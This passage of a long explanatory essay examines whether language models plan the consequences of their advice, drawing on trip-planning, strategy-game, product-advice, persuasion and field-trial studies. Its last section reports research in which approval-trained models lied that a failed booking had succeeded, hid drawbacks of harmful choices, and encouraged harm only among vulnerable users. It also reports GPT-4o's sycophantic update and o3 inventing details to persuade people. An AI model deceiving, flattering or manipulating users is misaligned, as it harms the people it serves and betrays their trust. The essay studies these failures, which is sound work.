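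When the researchers added a one-sentence statement that the model's second choice was correct, the model nearly always switched if it had been undecided, and it switched in 62.5 per cent of cases even when it had been at least 95 per cent sure of its eventual move. A neutral sentence changed the choice less than 10 per cent of the time. The statement that the second choice was correct contained no forecast. This result agrees with the pruning test, in which a few paragraphs about the chosen move accounted for nearly all of the effect.

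The same model sometimes failed to act on a consequence it could state. In three examples, it walked into a wall even though it correctly reported that the way was blocked when asked separately. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025) calls this kind of failure a knowing-doing gap. It tests for the gap by having a model calculate a value for each available action, then checking whether the model takes the one with the highest value.

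So a trace can strongly influence a decision even when the model doesn't use it well. The model in the grid followed reasoning about a position it wasn't in, although checking that reasoning against the grid would have exposed the mismatch. A bakery owner who reads a trace can at least make a similar check by comparing its description of the contract with the contract itself.

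## Tests of practical advice and its consequences

People ask chatbots for help with a holiday, a car, a relationship or a struggling shop much more often than for moves in four-in-a-row. A program can check an itinerary against a list of requirements in seconds, but business advice takes far longer to judge. Researchers who test everyday advice therefore either choose questions with checkable answers or track what happens to the people who asked.

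### Planning a trip on a budget

*TravelPlanner* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gave language models 1,225 requests for trips of three, five or seven days. A harder request might specify a starting city, a state to visit, dates and a budget for four people who want Mexican food and refuse to fly. The model looks up transport, hotels and restaurants in a closed database of about four million entries, then writes a plan for each day.

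A program checks the plan against the traveller's wishes and against eight common-sense rules that the request doesn't mention. A plan fails if it breaks even one rule, for example by using the same restaurant twice, booking fewer nights than the hotel's minimum or including a flight that isn't in the database. A model that met each of the eight rules 90 per cent of the time, independently, would meet all of them in only 43 per cent of its plans.

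In early 2024, GPT-4 found a valid plan for 0.6 per cent of requests and the other four models for none. Graduate students found one for every request, in about 12 minutes on average. The models' scores predate reasoning models, so they are only of historical interest. Some of the failures had little to do with planning, because models repeated searches that had already failed or entered the wrong details. NATURAL PLAN, another benchmark from 2024, contains similar problems about trips, meetings and calendars but puts the relevant information in the prompt, so a model can't fail by searching badly.

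A model would find it hard to pass TravelPlanner by recalling an itinerary. Xie and colleagues based each budget on the cost of a plan the students had found, so a standard trip would often be too expensive. A costly hotel on the first night also leaves less money for the last. A high score would therefore be good evidence that a model can fit choices together. It would be weaker evidence of foresight, because the model can look up the prices and rules that matter, unlike the consequences of the bakery owner's hotel contract.

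### Advising a player in a strategy game

*CIVWORLDBENCH* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can predict consequences that nobody has listed. It used Freeciv, an open-source game in which civilisations build cities, do research, trade and fight over hundreds of turns. An experimenter can save a game, change one thing, and play both versions to see what difference it makes.

Eleven models had to predict such differences, for example after the experimenters added gold to a treasury or destroyed a city. The main measure, called capture, compares predicted effects with actual ones:

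capture = 1 − (sum of |predicted effect − actual effect|) / (sum of |actual effect|)

Perfect predictions score 1, and a model that always predicts no effect scores 0. If a change adds 10 points and the model predicts 25, its capture is 1 − 15/10, or −0.5.

In the standard worlds, all eleven models scored below zero. Claude Opus 5 did best, at −0.08, and nine models scored below −0.3. Chance events in the game rule out a perfect score, but they can't explain negative scores, since predicting no change would have scored 0. Most models were better than chance at predicting whether a quantity would rise or fall, but they misjudged the size of the effect and reacted about as strongly to placebo changes, which made little or no difference, as to real ones.

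Li and colleagues then tested whether models could give useful advice. Another model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, played the game and wrote a plan for the next 20 turns. It revised this plan once on its own and once after advice from each of four models: Opus, GPT-5.6 Sol, Kimi K3 and a second copy of itself. That produced six plans, including the original, for each of 36 saved games, and the experimenters played each plan four times.

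No adviser clearly improved on the plan the player had reviewed alone. The plans revised with Opus scored 1.28 points more on average and those revised with Sol 1.40 more, but both differences could be due to chance. The advice was more useful as a source of alternatives. Li and colleagues picked the plan that did best in two of the runs and measured its score in the other two. Picking from all six plans gave a result 2.36 points higher than picking from the player's own two. Some of that gain may come from having more plans to choose from, because the comparison didn't include four extra plans the player had written without help.

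The advisers also forecast how each of the six plans would turn out. Picking a plan by these forecasts, without trial runs, produced no clear gain for any adviser. The models could help produce good plans but couldn't reliably identify them, so in terms of Karnofsky's loop, they were better at proposing actions than at predicting and scoring the outcomes. This seriously limits their use to the bakery owner, who can't do trial runs of the next two years before she signs.

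### Two recommendations to strengthen the defences

Li and colleagues describe two cases, chosen after they had seen the results, in which similar advice had opposite effects. In the first, the player had nine cities, 83 gold and enemy riflemen nearby. It planned to abandon two cities because a calculator had given them a 100 per cent chance of falling. Opus pointed out that this was the chance of losing a city if the enemy attacked it, not the chance that the enemy would attack. It also recommended buying another defender for a third city, which would reduce that city's risk of falling if attacked from 81 to 3 per cent.

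The player bought that defender for 60 gold and moved another into one of the cities it had written off. After 20 turns, it had an average of 3.75 cities left, compared with 1.75 under the original plan, and its score was 22 points higher.

In the second case, the player had eight cities and 665 gold, and was concentrating on research. Sol estimated a 7 per cent chance of losing any city in the next 20 turns, but still recommended extra defences and an earlier tax rise. The player followed this advice and planned to raise taxes even sooner than Sol had suggested. It kept all eight cities under both the original and revised plans, but the revised plan left it 8 points worse off because of the lost research.

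Strengthening the defences is standard advice in this kind of game, so either recommendation could be a recalled plan. Opus's correction is harder to explain by recall, because it depended on a misreading in this particular plan. But Opus didn't foresee the game well. It expected the original plan to score roughly 132 to 174, and the actual scores were between 83 and 111.

The experiment can't establish whether the advisers planned, because Li and colleagues gave them all the same position and didn't alter it to see whether the advice changed. They could have made the hostile neighbour friendly in the saved game and asked Opus again. If it still recommended spending most of the gold on a defender, recall would be a more likely explanation than planning.

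### From reading a request to picking a product

A recommendation can also go wrong before its consequences become relevant. *Can LLMs Give Good Product Advice?* (Hallak, Ziser and Chechik, 2026) divides product advice into stages and lists 19 ways it can fail. The model has to extract the facts from a request, decide which are requirements and which are preferences, list possible products, remove the unsuitable ones and rank the rest.

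Suppose a family needs a car with at least six seats for under $20,000. A model may record both requirements correctly and then filter for five seats. It may narrow "SUV or minivan" to "SUV only", or treat a remark about harsh winters as a demand for all-wheel drive. In each case the recommendation could look reasonable to someone who saw only the car's name.

Hallak and colleagues compared 3,129 car recommendations from seven models with the type of transmission or drivetrain the buyer had asked for. Clear violations were rare, though few answers were specific enough to check. The researchers confirmed that 356 recommendations met the requirement and 34 didn't, but could not classify the rest. Half of the 34 came from one small model, Mistral-14B, and none came from GPT-5 or Claude Opus.

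Other tests measured separately whether a model listed a product and whether it chose it. Llama-70B listed up to 40 products for each request, and the researchers checked whether the list included any that Reddit users had named in reply to the same request. If it did, they checked how often the model chose one of these matches.

| Type of product | Lists that included a Reddit product (%) | Choices that matched one, when it was on the list (%) |
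|---|---|---|
| Laptops | 95.5 | 47.0 |
| Cars | 76.6 | 26.5 |
| Headphones | 57.1 | 39.3 |

A model that disagrees with Reddit may still be right, so these figures don't measure the quality of the advice. A better test used shopping searches, each with one product labelled as an exact match and three labelled as irrelevant. Claude chose the match 73.6 per cent of the time and GPT-5 70.2 per cent, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. Shortened product titles and wrong labels may explain some of the misses.

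Hallak and colleagues examine only what the models wrote, and they don't treat it as a record of how the models reached their choices. Their framework also has no separate stage for predicting the consequences of a purchase. It treats low running costs as a preference to weigh, but judging whether a car meets that preference requires a forecast of its fuel and repair costs. A model that had learned which cars reviewers recommend to large families could pass every stage without making such a forecast.

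In one test, four models chose from five products, given either the buyer's request or only an instruction to pick the best overall. All four chose the Reddit product more often when given the request. This suggests they weren't just ranking products by reputation, but they could still have been matching types of buyer to types of product. The test was also flawed because always choosing the least popular product, without reading the request, would have scored higher than every model.

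### Ratings by people who imagine the results

Advice about someone's life can't be checked against a fixed standard, so researchers often ask people to judge whether it would help. In *When AI Gives Advice*, Kumar, Chahal and colleagues (2026) recruited 161 people who worked in fields such as teaching, counselling and human resources. The participants read posts from a Reddit forum about self-discipline and ranked four unlabelled answers to each. Two answers were popular comments written by people, including the one with the most votes, and the other two came from GPT-4o and GPT-5.

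The raters ranked the answers by overall effectiveness, then by how much the person would benefit from following them for several months. Both models beat the top human comment, and their lead was larger in the long-term ranking.

These rankings measure what the raters expected, and nobody followed the advice to see whether they were right. The way the answers were presented may also have influenced the rankings. In a second experiment, 49 new raters compared edited versions of the answers. Overall, they ranked human comments revised by a model highest, and the revision had made those comments almost three times as long. When the raters considered long-term benefit, they ranked GPT-4o's revised answers first.

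The models may have seen many of the original posts in training. Kumar and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with 20 posts from November 2025, and GPT-4o again did better than the top comment, though the only raters were three of the co-authors. But a new post can describe an old problem. Standard advice on getting up early, for example, fits a post from 2025 as well as one from 2022. The comparison therefore can't show whether a model repeated standard advice or worked out a plan for one person.

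### People who followed the advice

*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial of 2,302 people in the UK. Most participants talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes about their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked to it about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6 per cent of the first group said they had followed its advice, as did 59.5 per cent of the control group, who had evidently picked up some suggestions too.

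The people who had discussed personal problems ended up with no better well-being than those who had discussed hobbies. The advice may still have been good, because a useful tip about a job application may not affect someone's general well-being within three weeks, even if it gets them the job later.

The trial also varied how much GPT-4o knew about each person. When it could read their survey answers, 77.7 per cent followed its advice, compared with 73.6 per cent when it couldn't, and they reported higher well-being. This comes close to testing premise 2 of the argument, that the best action depends on the asker's circumstances. But a model can use personal details to fill in a template or sound attentive without working out what its suggestions would lead to, and the trial could not show which of these GPT-4o was doing.

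*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) reports a five-day trial of relationship advice with 992 people, which also varied the information the model had. The trial measured how close participants felt to the AI, how much they relied on it and what they disclosed, but not whether the advice helped their relationships, so it provides even less evidence about planning.

Developers rarely measure the later effects of advice either. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that training on people's immediate preferences between answers teaches models to please users in the moment. Later effects are hard to observe and to trace to any one answer. If the argument is right, that part of training does little to reward looking ahead on the user's behalf, whereas Sokoban training rewarded networks much more strongly for looking ahead.

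### An AI adviser for Kenyan businesses

The most direct evidence about business advice comes from a field experiment with 640 small-business owners in Kenya, reported in *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2024). Half of the owners could message a GPT-4-based adviser on WhatsApp. The other half received business guides, which hardly anyone seems to have used. The researchers then asked both groups about their revenue and profits.

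According to the published version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, the adviser had no clear effect on average. Businesses that had been doing poorly did nearly 10 per cent worse because of it, while those that had been doing well may have done more than 15 per cent better.

Weaker and stronger owners had asked similar questions and received similar answers. A program trained to guess from the adviser's answers which group an owner belonged to did no better than chance. Each owner received about two dozen suggestions, and the groups' results seem to have differed because they acted on different ones. Weaker owners were more likely to cut prices or advertise, which loses money if it doesn't bring in enough customers. Stronger owners made more specific changes, such as renting out gaming accessories at an internet café or finding another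 source of power during blackouts. This explanation comes from an exploratory analysis of what owners wrote, so it is less certain than the effect on performance.

Otis and colleagues report in their online appendix that they told the adviser to answer each question with three to five strategies, so it never had to commit to one. This left the hardest part, choosing a strategy, to the owners. A longer list was little help to an owner who couldn't predict which strategy would work.

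Much of the advice looks recalled. Community engagement, market research and loyalty programmes were among the most frequent suggestions. In one published conversation, a milk seller had raised prices after a supplier did, and was losing customers. The adviser suggested, among other things, giving away a litre with every ten bought, which cuts the price per litre by about 9 per cent. It hadn't asked what the milk cost the seller, so it couldn't work out whether any profit would be left.

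The seller later reported that customers weren't taking to new products such as cheese and yoghurt. After failing with yoghurt, the seller asked again what to add, and the adviser first suggested making cheese.

One conversation can't represent the 4,810 messages that owners sent. GPT-4 also answered without a reasoning trace, so current models may do better. The experiment measures the effect of having an adviser, but it can't separate the effects of planned and recalled advice on profits, because every owner with access received whatever mixture of the two the model produced.

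### Changing the best option but not the usual advice

An experimenter could separate planning from recall by varying a detail that changes the best option but not the usual advice. In the bakery example, the new shop's rent is such a detail. The hotel contract brings in $36,000 over two years, and moving would bring in the same amount at a rent of about $5,333 a month.

| Version of the question | Better option over two years | Recommendation if the model recalls | Recommendation if it plans well |
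|---|---|---|---|
| The new shop's rent is $5,200 | Moving ($38,400) | The usual one | Move |
| The new shop's rent is $5,500 | Signing (moving brings in $33,000) | The usual one | Sign |
| The rent is $5,200 and the hotel has a different name | Moving ($38,400) | The usual one | Move |
| The figures match the first version, but the business is a falconry centre | Moving ($38,400) | Unpredictable | Move |

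Changing the hotel's name serves as a control. The models in the Freeciv experiments reacted strongly to changes that did almost nothing, so if a new name also changes the model's advice, different advice in the first two versions is weak evidence about planning. Models can also give different answers to the same question, so the experimenter would have to repeat each version many times.

These versions include every figure, which makes them close to school maths problems. A harder set would leave the decisive consequence unstated. For example, the hotel might want 300 rolls by six each morning, and the owner might mention elsewhere that her only oven is full until eight. The model would have to infer that taking the contract means giving up existing sales.

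A field experiment could give some business owners advice the model wrote for them, and give others advice it wrote for a different business of the same type and size. Both groups would receive equally polished advice, so a difference in profits would show how much it helped to consider the owner's own situation. The difference wouldn't show whether the model had planned or filled in a template, unless the owners' circumstances also varied as in the table. The model would need to recommend one option, because otherwise the owners would make the choice themselves.

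Such a trial would have to be large, because small businesses' profits vary so much. The usual formula for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of *d* standard deviations is 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / *d*² people per group. Detecting a tenth of a standard deviation would take about 1,570 owners per group, or fewer with data on their earlier profits. The Kenyan experiment had about 320 in each. Simulated businesses would be cheaper, and researchers could replay them as they replay Freeciv, but the accuracy of the results would depend on how closely the simulated customers resembled real ones.

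## Planning the effect of an answer on the listener

An adviser who plans for the listener's reaction, as premise 7 describes, might choose words that make moving feel manageable to the bakery owner. An adviser paid by the hotel could use the same skill to get her to sign the contract. To find out whether language models plan for reactions, researchers need tasks in which success depends on what another person believes and wants.

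### Planning theory of mind

Theory of mind is the ability to understand behaviour in terms of beliefs and desires. In the best-known test, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, someone moves the marble to a box, and the test-taker is asked where Sally will look when she comes back. In *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?*, Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2025) point out that a test-taker can answer correctly without thinking about Sally's beliefs, by using the rule "people look for things where they last saw them".

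Planning theory of mind means using a causal model of another person's beliefs and desires to plan how to influence them. For example, if Sally's marble has been moved from a basket to a box without her knowing, someone who wants her to open the box has to work out that she wants the marble, that she thinks it is in the basket, and that telling her about the move would change where she looks.

### The MindGames task

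To test this ability, Moore and colleagues built a game called MindGames, in which a persuader tries to get a target to choose one of three proposals. In one scenario, the proposals are school lunch plans that affect the school's budget, the students' choice of food and animal welfare. The persuader knows all nine effects, three for each plan, but the target does not know four of them.

Suppose the persuader wants plan A, and the target likes all three things. Each good effect adds one point to a plan's score, and each bad effect subtracts one. An effect the target doesn't know about counts as zero. Asterisks mark the missing facts.

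| Plan | Budget | Choice | Animal welfare | Target's score at first | After two disclosures | With all the facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1* | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| B | +1* | 0 | +1* | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| C | −1* | +1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The target starts out preferring C. To win, the persuader has to reveal that A would help the budget and that C would hurt it. Either fact alone produces a tie, and in a tie the target keeps its earlier choice. The persuader must also keep quiet about B, because a target that learns both of B's advantages will choose B. Every game has this structure, so a persuader can't win by praising only its own proposal or by telling the target everything.

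Which facts to disclose depends on the target's values. If this target had wanted the school to spend more, learning that A saves money would have made it less likely to choose A. The values vary from game to game and can be odd; some targets, for example, dislike student achievement.

A persuader who talks at random will rarely win. Two of the nine facts are useful, two are harmful and five make no difference. If the persuader reveals *n* facts at random, possibly repeating some, the chance of winning is

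(7/9)ⁿ × [1 − 2(6/7)ⁿ + (5/7)ⁿ]

The first part is the chance of avoiding both harmful facts, and the part in brackets is the chance that both useful facts then come up. The result peaks at 7.5 per cent when *n* is 6. The researchers rounded this up to a baseline of 10 per cent.

In open games, the persuader can see the target's information and preferences, and could win with a single message. In hidden games, the persuader has to ask about them. The target is a program that answers questions truthfully, gives no information unless asked, and accepts every fact it is given. Only facts that change its scores can change its choice, so rhetoric has no effect.

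### The questions o1-preview didn't ask

The 2025 study compared 124 people with o1-preview, an early version of o1, over about 200 games of each kind. In open games, o1-preview won 78 per cent of the time and people won 22 per cent. In hidden games, people won 29 per cent, while o1-preview did not do significantly better than the 10 per cent baseline.

This may be because a persuader who shares facts before asking questions might reveal one without knowing it is harmful, and can't take it back. In conversations from hidden games, o1-preview revealed an average of 2.3 facts in its first message, compared with 0.5 for people. People asked about everything the target knew and liked in about 40 per cent of games, while none of the five models in the study did so in more than 23 per cent.

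Moore and colleagues then tried variations on the hidden game, with 20 games of each. When o1-preview had seen an example of a successful game, it won 60 per cent. When it had to choose explicitly on each turn between asking and disclosing, it won 80 per cent, about as often as in open games. The samples are small, but the large improvement suggests that o1-preview could use the answers to its questions and had mostly failed to seek them. GPT-4o and two Llama models also asked more questions in these variations, but didn't win more often.

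### o3 against a program and against people

Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, repeated the experiment with o3, a later OpenAI reasoning model, and then replaced the program with human targets. In the second experiment (152 participants), the researchers told the targets what to like and paid them a bonus for choosing accordingly. In the third (79 participants), the targets followed their own preferences, which the researchers had estimated from a survey. The table gives the percentage of games each persuader won, with the number of games in brackets. The results for human persuaders against the program are from 2025.

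| Target | Persuader | Hidden games | Open games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program | o3 | 6 (about 200) | 65 (about 200) |
| Program | People | 29 (202) | 22 (199) |
| People with assigned values | o3 | 51 (43) | 66 (35) |
| People with assigned values | People | 34 (44) | 35 (62) |
| People with their own values | o3 | 43 (23) | 94 (18) |
| People with their own values | People | 37 (57) | 54 (48) |

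Against the program, o3 repeated o1-preview's pattern. In hidden games it asked an average of 4.7 questions, not far below the human average of 6.1, but it disclosed 5.3 facts, compared with 2.5 for humans. In one game about AI policy, it opened by saying that a proposal would speed up development and raise public trust, and learned only after its fourth message that the target disliked both. It then claimed that the proposal's effect on safety was about three times as large as the others, but the target's choice didn't change. The game specifies only the direction of each effect, not its size.

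Against people, o3 won more often than human persuaders did. The difference was statistically significant in open games but not in hidden ones.

These comparisons exclude every game in which the target's first choice didn't fit the target's values, which removed 182 games from the second experiment and 224 from the third. The 94 per cent figure therefore represents 17 wins out of 18. When the researchers put the excluded games back, o3 still beat human persuaders in open games in both experiments, and in the third it also beat them in hidden games.

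### Persuasion without the right facts

The researchers also calculated what the program would have chosen after each conversation with a human target. In the hidden games of the second experiment, o3 persuaded 51 per cent of people, but the same disclosures would have persuaded the program only 2 per cent of the time. Human persuaders succeeded with 34 per cent of people, and their disclosures would also have persuaded the program 2 per cent of the time. So the human persuaders who won also rarely made the careful disclosures needed to persuade the program.

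Part of the explanation is that people are more cooperative. They volunteered what they cared about, and when two proposals tied, they may have been willing to choose the one the persuader was arguing for. This did them little harm. In the second experiment, they never chose a worse proposal than the program would have, and in 19 per cent of games they chose a better one.

In the third experiment, persuaders could also change what people cared about, or simply sound well informed. In a conversation about ocean energy, o3 described turbines that shelter fish and a kelp restoration fund that would receive 2 per cent of revenue. The game specified only whether each proposal would raise or lower energy production, marine health and coastal income, so o3 must have made up those details.

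Moore and colleagues conclude that o3 can influence people without planning theory of mind. On their account, people can build a causal model of a listener when they have to, while o3 relies on learned associations between situations and ways to persuade. Those associations are usually enough because human listeners are cooperative and respond to a confident stream of relevant-sounding information.

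A much larger study supports the view that persuading someone takes little knowledge of that person. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 19 language models discuss political issues with 76,977 people in the UK. Giving a model information about the person added only 0.43 percentage points to the average change in opinion. Telling it to focus on facts and evidence raised the average change from 8.34 points to 10.60. The number of checkable claims explained 44 per cent of the variation in persuasiveness between conditions, but the prompts that produced the most claims also tended to make those claims less accurate.

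Other studies have found larger effects from tailoring. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) calls the findings conflicting and describes political experiments in which tailoring was the most effective strategy. Even so, a model that fills its messages with claims can evidently persuade many people without working out what any of them believes.

### Planning that MindGames could miss

The experiments are stronger evidence that influence doesn't require planning than that o3 can't plan. To win a hidden game, a model must find out what the target believes and wants, and work out which facts will change its choice. Moore and colleagues note that o3 seems good at the second skill and bad at the first. The target is a program that never objects or explains itself as a person would, so it may be an unfair test of the first skill. A model trained on ordinary conversation may expect listeners to reveal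 their preferences unprompted. But planning includes noticing what one needs to find out, and o3 kept making its case to a target it knew almost nothing about.

o3 also won 65 per cent of open games, which required it to share the two useful facts and withhold the two harmful ones far more often than it would have by chance. If it chose which facts to share by predicting what the target would do on hearing them, it was planning the target's reaction.

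Instead of predicting the target's choice, o3 might have followed a simple rule, such as "mention whatever the target would like about your proposal or dislike about its current favourite". In the school lunch example, this rule selects exactly the right two facts. The researchers acknowledge that their baseline doesn't rule out such shortcuts. GPT-4o and the Llama models won at most 20 per cent of open games, so if o3 uses such a rule, not every fluent model applies it. To test for prediction, an experimenter could edit o3's reasoning to change its prediction of the target's next choice, then check whether o3 discloses a different fact.

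### GPT-5 and other people's beliefs

Newer models do better on some related tasks. In *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026) asked six models to give simulated characters particular beliefs by moving people and objects between rooms. For example, a model can make a character wrongly believe that the coffee machine is in the kitchen by letting her see it there, sending her out and then moving the machine. Harder goals involved several beliefs at once, or one character's beliefs about another character's beliefs.

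GPT-5 succeeded on about 80 per cent of the 600 tasks and was the only model to outperform the 40 human participants. Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded on just under half of the 440 tasks that required a false belief. Claude 3.5 Haiku succeeded on none of those 440, although it had planned the rhyme in the rabbit couplet, so a model can evidently plan its own words without being able to plan what someone else will believe.

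GPT-5's result is good evidence of planning because each task took several actions and their order mattered. But the characters always went where they were told, and the model had nothing to find out by asking. GPT-5's success also varied more between settings, such as a hospital and a wedding, than people's did, and Slater and colleagues don't rule out that the model used shortcuts.

In the rock-paper-scissors experiments in *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (2026), GPT-5 also modelled its opponent well, forming accurate beliefs at every level of "she thinks that I think" reasoning. This ability would help an adviser anticipate the bakery owner's reaction, but the adviser might still fail to ask what worries her about moving.

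### Letting another program predict the reaction

Developers can also use a separate model to make the missing predictions. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a version of GPT-4o to predict how much a reply would change a listener's opinion. At each turn, a chatbot produced 12 or 20 possible replies, and the system sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This is Karnofsky's loop of predicting, scoring and choosing, with replies as the actions. The method made the open models they tested 2.32 percentage points more persuasive. The system as a whole planned one turn ahead, but the model that wrote the replies didn't need to plan.

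*ToMAP* (2025) describes a language model built to persuade, with two added modules that give it information about its opponent's thoughts. Its developers then trained it by trial and error in conversations with another language model.

### Learning what pleases users

A model can also learn during training which kinds of replies users like. If developers reward those replies, they become more common, and the model doesn't have to predict anyone's reaction during a conversation.

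In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained small chat models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, a user wanted to book a trip, but the booking system failed and the user couldn't see the error. Admitting the error tended to earn a thumbs-down, so the model learned to say that the booking had gone through. When the researchers filtered such lies out of the training data, the model learned to talk users out of the trip instead.

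In another setting, simulated users sought advice on whether to do something harmful, such as trying a drug. Those who went ahead had a good experience and gave higher ratings later in the conversation. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks, and many more users went ahead. The researchers call this setup unrealistic, but it shows that training can teach a model to change what people do, as well as how they feel about an answer.

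The trained models could also be selective. In simulated therapy conversations, only 2 per cent of users rewarded the model for encouraging harmful behaviour. The model learned to recognise these users from their descriptions and encouraged their harmful behaviour, but still gave the other users appropriate advice.

None of this required the model to plan while replying. It had already learned in training which replies earned approval from which users, so it only had to recognise the situation. The conversations lasted one or two turns, and attempts to train on conversations of up to ten turns didn't produce much more harmful behaviour. Some reasoning traces described manipulating the user, supposedly for the user's own good. But the traces nearly always contained a justification for whatever training had rewarded, so they are weak evidence of how the model chose its reply.

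These experiments had no real users, but something similar happened to ChatGPT in April 2025. An update to GPT-4o made it flatter users, validate their doubts and urge impulsive actions, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings probably contributed. In small trials before the launch, users had seemed to like the new version. OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

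*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) explains mathematically how flaws in human ratings can lead a model to favour agreement over accuracy. According to *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026), common tests confuse how strongly a user's opinion influences a model with how confident the model was in its original answer. A model that was unsure to begin with will change its answer more easily, so a change isn't always an attempt to please the user.

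In *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model trained on approval learns to please particular people or becomes more lenient with everyone. They trained a small Qwen model on the reactions of simulated users, some of whom privately wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong. They then gave it 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and readers decide who was at fault.

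Each time these users' share of the training mix rose by 10 percentage points, the model became 3 to 4 points more likely to tell a poster who was at fault that they weren't in the wrong. It could still distinguish between posters who were at fault and those who weren't, but it sided with both more often. When the training conversations stated what each user wanted, the model instead sided with nearly everyone who wanted validation, whether or not they were at fault, and became stricter with the rest.

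The model's general leniency looks like a habit. When posters who were at fault asked to be told if they were in the wrong, its tendency to clear them still rose by 11 points, compared with 13 when they made no request. An explicit request for honesty should have made a larger difference if the model had been choosing each reply by predicting how that person would take it. The model might give a bakery owner who is keen on the hotel contract much the same encouragement whether she asks to be told if it is a mistake or only wants to hear that she is right.
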